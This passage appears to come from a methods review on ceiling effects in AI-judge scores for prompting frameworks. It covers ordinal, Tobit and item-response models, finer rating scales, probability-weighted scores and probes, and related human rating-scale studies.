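Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, automate tests of this kind. Their software takes a description of what a judge is supposed to measure, generates relevant changes to the text, and predicts how each should affect the score. It then checks that each change suits the criterion, that the altered text contains the change, and that the prediction applies to it. These steps matter because the same edit can affect different scores in opposite ways. Extra detail, for example, should lower a score for concision but may raise one for coverage. In tests of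 11 judges on whether text was faithful to its source, the resulting ranking closely matched one based on human labels (correlation 0.852).

The original output also needs a second rating, because a judge may change its score even when the output hasn't changed. *EngTrace* inserted one error into each of 120 correct engineering solutions. Half of the errors were wrong digits and half were conceptual. A judge got credit for catching an error only if it flagged the altered step and accepted the original one.

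Testing a judge on planted errors can make it look better than it is. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that decides whether to withhold AI answers to questions about databases. Its judge-based checks withheld 70% to 90% of answers with planted errors, but the system withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the AI model produced naturally. Even when the judge spotted one kind of planted error, in 58 answers, 11 of those answers still passed.

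Asking the judge to list faults as well as give a GA score would therefore help. If it doesn't mention the missing recommendation, it either overlooked the defect or did not recognize that the user needed one. If it mentions the defect and still gives a 5, either the rubric allows a 5 despite the defect or the judge is lenient. Adding defects one at a time would show how much worse an output can get before it loses its 5.

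### Asking people about the 5s

People can also re-rate outputs that scored 5, without knowing the judge's scores. The sample should include some lower-scoring outputs so that the raters don't learn to expect a 5. In Peng's later study, two people rated 25 outputs that had scored 5 despite missing parts of the full prompt, and their ratings averaged 3.12.

Asking for two ratings, one before and one after people see the gold intent, would help to separate the causes:

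| Before seeing the gold intent | After seeing it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | The output is good, the task is easy, or the bar for a 5 is too low |
| Below 5 | Below 5 | The judge is lenient |
| 5 | Below 5 | The judge lacked information |

Choosing between the explanations in the first row requires a further question, such as whether people clearly prefer some outputs that scored 5 to others. If they do, the standard for a 5 is too low. The second row assumes that people apply the rubric correctly, so it requires several raters and a check that they agree. Peng's two raters agreed on GA scores hardly more often than chance would predict. Their low average is therefore a reason to doubt the judge's 5s, but not a reliable measure of how far off those scores were.

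## Can better statistics recover the difference from scores already collected?

Better statistics can recover part of the difference, as long as the methods lost at least a few points. Suppose Method A and Method B each produce 100 outputs. Method A gets 95 scores of 5 and five of 4, for an average of 4.95. Method B gets 99 scores of 5 and one of 4, for an average of 4.99. Each technique below can be tried on these 200 scores.

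### Publishing the counts

The easiest improvement is to report how many outputs received each score, because different sets of scores can produce the same average. In Peng's three-framework experiment, CO-STAR's total fell about 12 points short of a perfect score, which could mean twelve outputs that scored 4 or three that scored 1. A company might accept twelve reports with small gaps but not three useless ones. AI-expanded 5W3H fell about 38 points short, which could mean anything from 10 to 38 imperfect outputs. The averages alone therefore don't prove that 5W3H had more imperfect outputs than CO-STAR, although it very probably did.

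### What ties do to rank tests

Rank tests use only the order of the scores, so unequal steps between scores don't matter. In the example, the Mann-Whitney test compares 10,000 pairs of outputs, one from each method. Method B's output scores higher in 495 pairs, Method A's scores higher in 95, and the other 9,410 are ties. If each tie counts as half a win, Method B wins 52% of the time.

So many ties reduce the variation in the ranks, and the test must be corrected for this. The p-value is about 0.10 with the standard correction and about 0.63 without it, so a researcher who left it out would miss what evidence there is.

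Even the corrected test adds nothing here, because when the scores take only two values it is almost the same as comparing the two top-score shares. An ordinary t-test also gives a p-value of about 0.10. As the ceiling grew stronger in Šimkovic and Träuble's threshold-model simulations, the t-test and the rank test also lost power at about the same rate. A trimmed t-test, which discards the highest and lowest values, did worse. With another kind of bounded score, however, the rank test detected the difference up to 25 percentage points more often than a t-test on transformed scores.

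To compare paired outputs, researchers often use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which in its usual form drops every pair with equal scores. Comparing CO-STAR with RISEN gives 540 pairs. If every imperfect output got a 4 and no pair contained two of them, the test would drop 519 pairs. RISEN would win 12 of the remaining 21 and CO-STAR 9. Tossing a fair coin 21 times would give a split at least that uneven about two-thirds of the time.

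### Ordinal regression

Ordinal regression fits the threshold model, in which cut-points divide latent quality into scores, to real data. Its cumulative probit version is:

P(score ≤ k) = Φ(cₖ − μ), for k = 1, 2, 3, 4

Here μ is a method's mean latent quality, cₖ is the cut-point between scores k and k + 1, and Φ(x) is again the proportion of a standard normal distribution below x. Each method has its own μ, but all methods share the cut-points because the same judge applies the same rubric. Software searches for the values of μ and cₖ that make the observed scores most probable. These values are in standard deviations of latent quality, and only the differences between methods are meaningful.

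No output in the example scored below 4, so only the top cut-point matters:

P(score = 5) = Φ(μ − c₄)

Method A's 95% share puts its latent mean 1.645 standard deviations above the cut-point, and Method B's 99% share puts its latent mean 2.326 above. The latent gap is therefore about 0.68 standard deviations, larger than a conventional medium effect, although the average scores differ by only 0.04.

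The uncertainty is just as large. The standard error of each method's estimate is approximately:

standard error ≈ √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) ÷ φ(z)

In this formula, p is the top-score share, n is the number of outputs, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at the cut-point. That height is tiny when few outputs lie near the cut-point, so the standard error is large. It is 0.21 for Method A, 0.37 for Method B and 0.43 for the gap between them. If the shares stayed at 95% and 99%, more outputs would narrow the intervals as follows:

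| Outputs per method | Latent gap, 95% interval | Gap in averages, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.16 to 1.52 | −0.01 to 0.09 |
| 500 | 0.31 to 1.06 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.42 to 0.95 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

With 100 outputs each, Method A could be slightly better, or Method B could be better by one and a half standard deviations. A single score can change the estimate greatly. If one more of Method B's scores had been a 4, the estimated gap would be 0.41, and if its only 4 had been a 5, the gap would be infinite. The probit doesn't strengthen the evidence for a difference, since its p-value is also about 0.1. But it does prevent readers from concluding that the methods are practically equal, as they might if they saw only the interval for the averages.

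The estimate also depends on assumptions that can't be tested with these scores. A cumulative logit model replaces the normal curve with the logistic curve, which has a similar shape but heavier tails. It fits the two shares equally well but gives a gap of 0.91 standard deviations, a third more than the probit. Both models assume that the methods have the same spread. One usable cut-point isn't enough to check this, so Method B could be more consistent rather than better on average.

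The same calculation works for Peng's frameworks, assuming that every imperfect output got a 4 and that the outputs are independent:

| Comparison | Latent gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CO-STAR over AI-expanded 5W3H | 0.54 | 0.25 to 0.82 |
| The same, without GPT-4o in Japanese | 0.19 | −0.16 to 0.54 |
| RISEN over CO-STAR | 0.12 | −0.23 to 0.47 |

The statistical analysis turns a difference of 0.048 points into about half a standard deviation, but most of that difference comes from one model in one language. The analysis can make a difference look larger, but it can't show whether that difference would appear again with other models.

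Šimkovic and Träuble tested how well an ordinal model recovers a known difference. Using realistic settings from the disputed study of cleanliness and moral judgement, they generated ratings at 50 levels of difficulty and fitted an ordered logit model to each set. The estimates stayed close to the true difference, but the intervals widened as the ceiling grew stronger. They call this "noisy inference" and consider it the best one can expect. The test favored the ordered logit model because the same kind of model had generated the data. When they fitted a beta-binomial model, which is also designed for bounded scores, the ceiling caused it to overestimate the difference.

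On the disputed question, the fitted models supported the same conclusion as the earlier simulation, that the ceiling would probably not have hidden an effect as large as the original one.

### Tobit models: "at least this much"

A Tobit model treats a maximum score as a lower limit on the true score. Each score contributes to the fit in one of two ways, where c is the ceiling and σ is the standard deviation of the true scores:

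| Observed score | Contribution to the fit |
|---|---|
| y, below the ceiling | φ((y − μ) ÷ σ) ÷ σ, the height of the bell curve at y |
| c, at the ceiling | 1 − Φ((c − μ) ÷ σ), the area of the curve from c upward |

*Investigating Ceiling Effects in Longitudinal Data Analysis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2008) tested this approach on simulated data in which people took a test five times. The true average rose steadily by 5.00 points. In the hardest case, 43% of people were at the ceiling on the last occasion. An ordinary growth model estimated the rise as 4.16 points and falsely showed progress slowing over time, while the Tobit model correctly estimated a steady rise of 5.00 points. Deleting the people who had reached the ceiling, or treating their top scores as missing, still gave biased results.

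They then analyzed how much 608 adults improved over four attempts to learn a 12-word list:

| Age | Top scores on the last attempt | Improvement, ordinary model | Improvement, Tobit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 to 39 | 44% | 3.57 words | 4.30 words |
| 40 to 59 | 31% | 3.87 words | 4.25 words |
| 60 to 97 | 16% | 3.81 words | 3.96 words |

The youngest group improved least according to the ordinary model and most according to the Tobit model. Researchers who use an ordinary model could likewise misrank prompting methods that receive the top score at different rates.

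Tobit models can also prevent false alarms. Wang and Li simulated two tests with equal true averages, but the second had 1.5 times the spread. With 500 people and 30% of first-test scores at the ceiling, an ordinary paired t-test wrongly found a difference 99% of the time. The two Tobit versions did so about 6% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

These successes depend on detailed scores below the ceiling. Wang and colleagues warn that the estimates can be biased if the true scores don't follow the distribution the model assumes. In their simulations, scores below the ceiling were continuous and at least 57% of people scored below it, so the model had plenty of information about the shape of the distribution. GA scores near saturation provide almost no information about that shape.

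A Tobit model fitted to Methods A and B with a shared spread estimates average qualities of about 8.6 and 10.1 on a scale that ends at 5, a gap of 1.5 rating points. These figures come from treating the six outputs rated 4 as having a quality of exactly 4, then extending a bell curve far above the ceiling. In standard deviations, the gap is 0.67, almost the same as the probit estimate. The Tobit model adds only the estimate in rating points, which comes from its assumptions, so ordinal regression is the better choice for GA.

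### Estimating task difficulty and judge severity

Item response models come from educational testing, where a pupil's score depends on both the pupil and the questions. In the simplest, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A pupil whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The many-facet Rasch model, which *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes, adds other influences on a score. For GA, it could take this form:

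ln(P(score k) ÷ P(score k − 1)) = method quality − task difficulty − judge severity − step k

Step k measures how hard it is to move from a score of k − 1 to k. If one judge's severity is 1 unit higher than another's, its odds of giving a 5 instead of a 4 are 2.7 times lower. Researchers have begun to use related models for AI judges. For example, *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) applies item response theory to language models that mark short answers.

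The adjustment matters most when methods are tested on different tasks or scored by different judges. If a researcher tests CO-STAR on easy tasks and RISEN on hard ones, their averages aren't comparable, but a statistical model can compare the two through a third method tested on both sets. Peng gave every framework the same 60 tasks and the same judge, so adjusting for difficulty would barely change the comparison.

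With only one judge, the model also can't separate the judge's severity from the rubric's steps, because a harsh judge using a lenient rubric could produce the same scores as a lenient judge using a harsh one. Estimating severity would require a second judge to rate at least some of the same outputs, and even then the model could estimate only how severe the judges are relative to each other.

Scores from the weaker prompts could also show which tasks are hard and where the lower cut-points lie. Each of Peng's tasks has 54 outputs across the six kinds of prompt, and many outputs from the plain and raw-data prompts scored below 5. Those lower scores couldn't show how far an output that scored 5 exceeds the top cut-point.

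Choi and colleagues used an item response model to check whether judges are consistent. They gave each judge four versions of its instructions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks, and one with some words replaced by synonyms. The model had one latent quality for each output across all four versions, but separate cut-points and a separate sensitivity to quality for each version. No judge met the study's consistency standards on every criterion.

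They also calculated reliability, the share of variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences:

reliability = variance of estimated qualities ÷ (variance of estimated qualities + average uncertainty)

A reliability of 0.7 is treated as acceptable. On a two-option rating of whether a line of dialogue was understandable, the seven judges' reliabilities were only 0.34 to 0.53. If a judge gave every output a 5 under every version of its instructions, all the estimated qualities would be identical and the reliability would be zero.

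Unused scores are a further problem because, as Choi and colleagues point out, their model needs at least one example of each score. If a judge gives only 3s, 4s and 5s, the model can estimate two cut-points rather than four, and those aren't directly comparable with the cut-points of a judge that uses the whole scale. Their answer is to compare the estimated qualities of the outputs instead. If a framework's outputs all scored 4 or 5, the model could estimate only one cut-point.

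### Nine outputs from one task

The intervals so far treat every output as a separate piece of evidence, although each of Peng's 60 tasks supplied nine outputs per framework. A common formula for the number of independent outputs that would carry the same information about a single framework's average is:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the total number of outputs, m is the number per task, and r is the correlation between outputs from the same task. If r were 0.2, the 540 outputs would provide about as much information as 208 independent ones.

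Comparing frameworks on the same tasks removes the shared difficulty, but some dependence remains. Suppose RISEN's field for steps makes it especially good for a beginner's guide to PyTorch, a programming tool. It may then beat CO-STAR on that task with every model and in every language. Those nine wins would show that RISEN suits this task, but they would say little about the next one. Roughly, the variance of the estimated difference between two frameworks is:

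variance ≈ ω² ÷ T + σ² ÷ (T × m)

T is the number of tasks, ω² measures how much the difference between the frameworks varies from task to task, and σ² here measures the remaining variation between paired outputs. Adding models and languages increases m, which reduces only the second term, while adding tasks reduces both terms.

A multilevel model deals with this by giving each task its own effect. This also changes the unit of measurement from the spread across all outputs to the spread within a task. If the tasks in the earlier example varied as much as the outputs within each task, the same top-score shares would give a latent gap of 0.96 instead of 0.68. A larger number from a multilevel probit therefore doesn't necessarily mean a larger practical difference.

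Some studies keep a single-level model and adjust only its standard errors. *Mood changes of children and adolescents in dance classes* did this with 4,059 ratings on a 1-to-7 scale, 28.8% of them at the maximum. The coefficient linking mood before class to mood afterward was 0.28 in a multilevel model without a correction for the ceiling and 0.63 in a single-level Tobit model with adjusted standard errors. The ceiling may explain much of the increase, but some could come from differences in how the models handle repeated ratings from the same child.

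In simulations for *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects*, single-level Tobit models didn't correct for these effects in analyses of patients' change scores, but multilevel ones appeared to do so under specific assumptions. The paper concludes that "design trumps analysis in most scenarios" and recommends choosing a measure without a ceiling.

Resampling whole tasks is a simpler way to get reliable intervals. The researcher draws 60 tasks at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the outputs from each drawn task together, and recalculates the gap. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the gap depends on the choice of tasks. But the method can fail near a ceiling. If RISEN's nine lost points all came from three tasks, about 5% of the draws would contain none of those tasks. In those draws, RISEN would have a perfect score and its probit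 estimate would be infinite.

### When every score is a 5

Claude's Chinese outputs averaged exactly 5.000 with AI-expanded 5W3H, CO-STAR and RISEN, so all 180 scores were 5s. No statistical model can rank the three frameworks from those scores. In a rank test, every score is tied, and in a t-test, the t statistic is zero divided by zero.

A probit model can't give a finite estimate of CO-STAR's mean, because all 60 scores are 5s. If the mean were 2 standard deviations above the top cut-point, the probability of 60 straight 5s would be 25%. At 3 standard deviations it would be 92%, and at 4 it would be 99.8%. A higher mean always fits the scores slightly better, so no value is the best fit. Software usually stops at some large number and reports an enormous standard error, but the estimate is meaningless. The same thing happens in 10 of the 27 combinations of framework, model and language.

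The perfect scores set a lower limit on each framework's latent quality but no upper limit. A framework with a true top-score share of 95% would get 60 straight 5s only about 5% of the time, so the true share is probably above 95% for all three.

A Bayesian analysis can give a finite answer because it combines the scores with a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before anyone sees the data. Choi and colleagues, for instance, gave latent quality a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With 60 perfect scores, however, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the prior for the distance between a framework's mean and the top cut-point is normal and centered on zero:

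| Standard deviation of the prior | Most probable distance after 60 scores of 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 3.6 |

The prior keeps the calculation stable, but it can't show which framework is better, because all three have the same scores and the same prior gives them the same estimate. If a researcher chose a different prior for each framework, any ranking would come from those choices.

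A more elaborate Bayesian model could use scores from other LLMs and languages. It might rank CO-STAR above 5W3H for Claude in Chinese because CO-STAR lost fewer points with GPT-4o in Japanese. That prediction could be reasonable if the frameworks behave similarly across LLMs and languages, but 5W3H lost the fewest points of the three in Peng's Chinese results, which gives reason to doubt it. Finding out which framework works best for Claude in Chinese would require new ratings or new outputs.

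## Does a finer scale reveal the hidden differences?

Peng recommends replacing the 1-to-5 scale with a 1-to-100 scale. A longer scale can separate outputs that used to tie at 5, but only if it leaves room above the old 5 and the judge can use that room reliably. In experiments with AI judges, longer scales broke many ties, but the judges often put the newly separated outputs in the wrong order.

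### More steps below the top, or more room above it

In the earlier threshold model, detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation near the top of the GA scale took about 350 outputs per method. The table shows how the same two methods, with latent means of 3.0 and 3.5, compare on each scale. The second column gives the latent quality an output needs for the maximum score.

| Scale | Cut-point for the top score | Average scores | Cohen's d | Outputs needed per method |
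|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, whole numbers | 1.5 | 4.927 and 4.976 | 0.21 | 350 |
| 1 to 5, with half points | 1.5 | 4.951 and 4.985 | 0.20 | 380 |
| 1 to 5, with unlimited decimals | 1.5 | 4.971 and 4.992 | 0.18 | 500 |
| 1 to 5, with every level made stricter | 3.5 | 3.927 and 4.317 | 0.45 | 76 |
| 1 to 7, with two levels above the old 5 | 3.5 | 5.927 and 6.317 | 0.45 | 76 |

Adding steps below the old maximum makes a comparison of averages slightly worse at detecting differences between prompting methods. Outputs just short of the top now lose only a fraction of a point, while the few very poor ones lose about as much as before and so account for more of the variation. Making the top score harder to reach cuts the number of outputs needed by almost four-fifths, even if the scale still has only five levels.

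A 1-to-100 scale adds steps between scores. It also raises the top of the scale if the judge reserves 100 for something better than what used to earn a 5, but not if 100 means what 5 used to mean. When the rubric doesn't specify what 100 means, the judge decides how to interpret it.

### Thirteen number ranges

In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score identical outputs using 13 different number ranges. The prompt asked for one number between a minimum and a maximum and didn't describe any levels in between. The table gives average scores, converted to a common scale from 0 to 100, for three of the test sets, Arena-Hard (difficult user requests), WritingBench (writing tasks) and MATH-500 (mathematics problems).

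| Range | Arena-Hard | WritingBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 97.4 | 89.9 | 86.5 |
| 0 to 10 | 93.3 | 84.5 | 86.8 |
| 0 to 100 | 93.3 | 85.9 | 87.8 |
| 0 to 1,000 | 93.9 | 86.3 | 87.4 |

On the two open-ended sets, which are more like GA, moving from a 0–5 scale to a 0–10 scale created some headroom, but raising the maximum to 100 or 1,000 created no more.

Headroom is useful only if better outputs get higher scores. Kim and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini score the outputs of eight models on Arena-Hard and MATH-500, using six of the ranges. The models' order never changed. On Arena-Hard, the gap between the top two shrank from 5.3 points on the 0–5 scale to 3.0 on the 0–100 scale. A smaller gap could still be easier to detect if the scores also varied less, but the published averages don't show whether they did. The eight models were also easy to rank, with averages from about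 42 to 96 on the 0–5 scale, so prompting methods that nearly tie would be a harder test.

The study directly measures discrimination, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. It was 0.934 for GPT-5.4, 0.913 for GPT-5-mini and 0.696 for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. These figures compare judges rather than score ranges, so they can't show whether a longer range helps, but they suggest that choosing a better judge can make a large difference.

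The judge's use of the maximum score is more revealing. On the 0–5 scale, nothing in the prompt ruled out a score such as 4.7, yet GPT-5-mini gave exactly 5 to 78.9% of 2,284 outputs. Many of these were correct answers to mathematics and science questions and may have deserved full marks. But the judge's favorite numbers also mattered:

| Range | Most common score | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|
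| 1.0 to 2.0 | 2.0 | 82.1% |
| 6.0 to 7.0 | 7.0 | 77.9% |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% |

When the maximum was 7.2, the judge still gave more than half of the outputs a 7.0. Those outputs were tied, but the share at the maximum score would make the ceiling seem much weaker. The same thing could happen on a 1-to-100 scale if a judge gave nearly every output a 95, and a judge offered 0 to 100 may use only about 20 of the numbers. Researchers who try a longer scale should therefore report the share of outputs at the most common score as well as at the maximum.

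Longer ranges don't necessarily bring model judges' scores closer to people's, either. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Everyone could use fractions on every scale, so the experiment separated the effect of the range from that of the number of steps. Average human and model scores agreed most on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale, although the best range differed between tasks.

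That measure of agreement checks whether the scores match, not whether they separate good outputs from excellent ones. Li and colleagues also compared each model's own scores across the three scales. The scores matched well when models rated how similar two sentences were or whether a text was toxic, but much less well when they rated open-ended answers and summaries. A researcher therefore can't convert old GA scores to the new scale by multiplying them by 20.

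### Breaking ties in the wrong direction

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) tested whether a longer scale puts outputs in the right order. They took 5,000 prompts, each with one response that GPT-4 had preferred and one it had rejected. Twelve judges rated each response separately, ten times on a 1-to-5 scale and ten times on a 1-to-10 scale.

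The ratings bunched near the top of the 10-point scale. Preferred responses often averaged above 8, but two of the strongest judges gave even the rejected ones averages between 7 and 8. Judges were also inconsistent when they rated the same response repeatedly. The most consistent gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent only 40% to 50%. If most scores fall between 7 and 9, a random change of one point can easily reverse the order of two responses.

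Girrbach and colleagues report strict agreement, the share of pairs in which the preferred response scored higher, and lenient agreement, which also counts ties as correct. Llama 70B's strict agreement rose from 50.1% on the 5-point scale to 61.2% on the 10-point scale, which looks like a clear success. But its lenient agreement fell from 92.6% to 88.3%. Subtracting strict from lenient agreement gives the tie rate, and the remaining pairs are those that the judge put in the wrong order:

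| Judge | Right, tied, wrong on 5 points | Right, tied, wrong on 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 50.1%, 42.5%, 7.4% | 61.2%, 27.1%, 11.7% |
| Selene 70B | 50.0%, 43.8%, 6.2% | 56.4%, 34.0%, 9.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 29.4%, 62.2%, 8.4% | 42.7%, 39.7%, 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 35.7%, 51.8%, 12.5% | 38.9%, 44.2%, 16.9% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 16.9%, 69.0%, 14.1% | 34.3%, 33.8%, 31.9% |
| Average of all 12 judges | 33.8%, 53.2%, 13.0% | 43.2%, 35.6%, 21.2% |

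Across the 12 judges, the tie rate fell by 17.6 percentage points on average. The share of correctly ordered pairs rose by 9.4 points and the share of wrongly ordered pairs by 8.2, which is barely better than breaking the ties at random. For five judges, including Qwen2.5 and InternLM2.5, wrong orderings rose more than correct ones. Llama 70B did much better, with correct orderings up 11.1 points and wrong ones up 4.3. These are net changes, so some pairs may have moved in the opposite direction. GPT-4's preferences are also an imperfect standard.

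The published 10-point prompt also contains an apparent mistake, since it describes ten levels but asks for a whole number between 1 and 5. The averages above 5 show that judges did use the longer scale, but the contradiction may have caused some of the errors.

In a second test, Girrbach and colleagues used ten collections of response pairs and broke ties at random. The 10-point scale was one to three percentage points more accurate than the 5-point scale for all seven judges, so a longer scale seems to help a little. But a falling tie rate is weak evidence of improvement, because even random scores would rarely tie on a 1-to-100 scale.

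### Scores between the whole numbers

A judge's printed score leaves out some information. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and before choosing each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A judge that prints a 5 may have given that token a probability of 99% or only 60%. A probability-weighted score uses all of the possible ratings:

weighted score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)

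Here P(5) is the probability that the judge gives a 5, and so on. Suppose a judge rates two market reports:

| Report | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Most likely score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 5 | 4.90 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 5 | 4.55 |

Both reports would normally get a 5, but the weighted scores put A ahead. If some of the probability goes to tokens that aren't ratings, the researcher divides each rating's probability by their total so that they add up to 1. Averaging many sampled ratings gives roughly the same result but takes more computation.

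This method could recover some of the differences that a ceiling hides. In the threshold model, the probability of a 5 keeps rising as an output's quality goes further above the top cut-point, so a probability of 99% would indicate a better output than 90%. But this works only if the judge's confidence rises with quality, as the model assumes. A judge may be very sure that a plain, adequate report meets the standard and less sure about an ambitious one that would help the user more.

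A lenient judge also inflates the weighted score, and the extra decimals don't correct for this. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) describes an ethics question about whether doctors could override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The rubric required the answer to say that they should not, but the answer defended overriding the refusal. GPT-4o-mini gave it a weighted score of 4.99 out of 5, while a DeepSeek model gave it 1.96.

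Girrbach and colleagues compared weighted scores with ordinary ratings on their ten collections of response pairs. The table below shows how often each judge put the preferred response first. The last two columns use methods explained below, and a dash marks a combination they didn't test.

| Judge | 5-point rating | 10-point rating | Weighted score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
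| Phi-4 | 72% | 74% | 80% | 76% | 79–80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 76% | 80% | 75% | – |
| Selene-1 70B | 75% | 78% | 82% | 74% | – |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 73% | 76% | 71% | 80% | – |
| Qwen3 14B | 72% | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Qwen3 32B | 72% | 75% | 57% | 80% | – |
| Prometheus 7B | 65% | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

Weighted scores beat 10-point ratings by four to six percentage points for three judges, more than the gain from doubling the number of levels. They did worse for the three Qwen models and failed completely for Prometheus, a model trained specifically as a judge, which didn't follow the new prompt. Some of the gains and losses may come from another difference between the prompts, since the judge wrote feedback before giving an ordinary rating but gave only a number for weighted scores.

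Girrbach and colleagues attribute the Qwen3 failure to poorly calibrated probabilities, but a simpler cause is also possible. The weighted scores went up to 10, and Qwen models write numbers one digit at a time. If the calculation used only the first token, it would have counted a 10 as a 1, and the best responses would have received some of the lowest scores. Liu and colleagues used a 1-to-5 scale for their weighted scores because a rating of 10 doesn't fit this single-token method.

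Girrbach and colleagues ran the test closest to choosing among several good outputs, using 1,000 prompts with responses from 22 models. They compared each judge's ranking with GPT-5-mini's, on a measure where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Selene's score rose from 0.40 with 10-point ratings to 0.48 with weighted scores, and Llama's rose from 0.30 to 0.45, but Qwen3 14B's fell from 0.40 to −0.15. Researchers should therefore test weighted scores on outputs of known quality before relying on them.

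Liu and colleagues trained a small language model using weighted scores from two judges as the reward, once on a 1-to-5 scale and once on a 1-to-7 scale. The trained models scored 0.263 and 0.254, respectively, on a set of health questions. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the paper's similar results, whose 95% intervals extended about 0.02 in each direction. The model scored 0.266 before training, so neither reward helped in this comparison. The experiment gives no reason to prefer seven levels, but it's a poor test of whether seven would separate good outputs better.

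Token probabilities are also not always available. Google's Gemini service didn't provide the ones Liu and colleagues needed, and DeepSeek-V3.1 stopped returning them before the team had finished all its runs.

### "Yes" probabilities and probes

Another approach is to ask the judge whether a response is good and use the probability of "yes" as the score. If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.93 for one response and 0.88 for another, the first ranks higher. This method beat 10-point ratings for all three Qwen models and Phi-4, but not for Llama, Selene or Prometheus.

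Most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, however, which creates another ceiling. The scores also correlated less strongly with human and GPT-4 ratings than 10-point ratings did, with an average correlation of 0.52 compared with 0.59 for Phi-4. A yes-or-no question may work well for separating acceptable reports from unacceptable ones, but two reports with probabilities of 0.998 and 0.999 are practically tied. Girrbach and colleagues point out that researchers can stretch such scores over a wider range without changing their order. Stretching adds no evidence that the order is right.

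A probe is a small program that uses the judge's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, to predict whether a response is good or bad. Researchers record these activations just before the judge gives its rating and train the probe on them, without changing the judge. Girrbach and colleagues trained some probes on preferred and rejected responses, and others on responses from strong and weak models.

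Probes were more accurate than 10-point ratings for all three judges tested, raising Prometheus's accuracy from 66% to 73%. This suggests that a judge's activations can contain useful information that is missing from its printed score. But for Phi-4 and Qwen3 14B, the probes' scores correlated less strongly with human and GPT-4 ratings than the 10-point ratings did. Girrbach and colleagues suspect that training on only two labels, good and bad, pushed the probes' scores toward the extremes.

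For GA, a probe trained on good and bad reports might only learn to recognize outputs that already score below 5. Separating CO-STAR from RISEN would probably require pairs of reports that both scored 5, along with people's judgments of which one served the user better. Collecting those judgments would take much of the work the probe was meant to save.

### How many options can people use?

Studies of human raters generally find that increasing the number of options from two or three to about seven makes ratings more reliable, and that adding more helps less. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate a shop or restaurant on scales with 2 to 11 options and on a 101-point scale. Most of them repeated the questionnaire one to three weeks later.

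| Options | Correlation between first and second ratings | Power to separate satisfied and dissatisfied customers (t) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.86 | 16.8 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 20.8 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 20.8 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 23.7 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 23.0 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 23.4 |

The 101-point ratings were significantly less repeatable than those with eight or nine options. They separated satisfied from dissatisfied customers somewhat better than five-point ratings, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

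A much larger study found that finer scales were generally more reliable. In *How continuous is continuous enough?* (Yang, Sung and Chou, 2026), 3,434 Taiwanese students rated their interest in different kinds of work on scales with 5 to 101 options or on a continuous sliding scale. Reliability, averaged over six areas of interest, rose from about 0.72 with five options to 0.80 with seven and 0.83 with nine. It was no higher with 20 options, but reached 0.87 with 101 and 0.88 on the sliding scale. Different groups of students used different scales, so some of the variation may come from differences between the groups.

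The disagreement could also come from the analysis. According to Yang and colleagues, Simms and colleagues found in 2019 that reliability stopped improving after seven options, even with a continuous scale. But Simms and colleagues had divided the continuous line into segments before calculating reliability, which can discard detail. *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions* cites the same work as evidence that personality questions with only two options can be as valid as those with more.

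Personality questionnaires usually combine answers to many questions, which makes up for coarse individual answers. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, finer scales helped short tests more than long ones. GA is a single rating, so extra steps should help it more than they would a 60-item test. However, none of these results shows that a finer scale removes a ceiling. Reliability measures how consistently a scale separates everyone who uses it, and it can rise even if those at the top remain tied.

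Research on patient satisfaction is closer to the GA problem because most patients give high ratings. *Designing questionnaires*, a survey of hospital patients, compared a short scale of labeled answers with a longer numerical scale that had labels only at its ends. The longer scale had a weaker ceiling effect, but its scores were still heavily skewed toward satisfaction. The number of options may explain only part of the improvement, because the two scales also ran in opposite directions. The short scale listed the positive answers first, and people tend to choose the first acceptable answer they see.

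### Putting something above "perfect"

The other fix is to change what the top scores mean. Some medical researchers do this when they expect mostly favorable answers. In *Transfer of Communication Skills to the Workplace during Clinical Rounds*, patients rated doctors in training by marking a 10-centimeter line that ran from "poorly satisfied" to "extremely satisfied". The researchers gave more of the line to positive opinions to spread them out.

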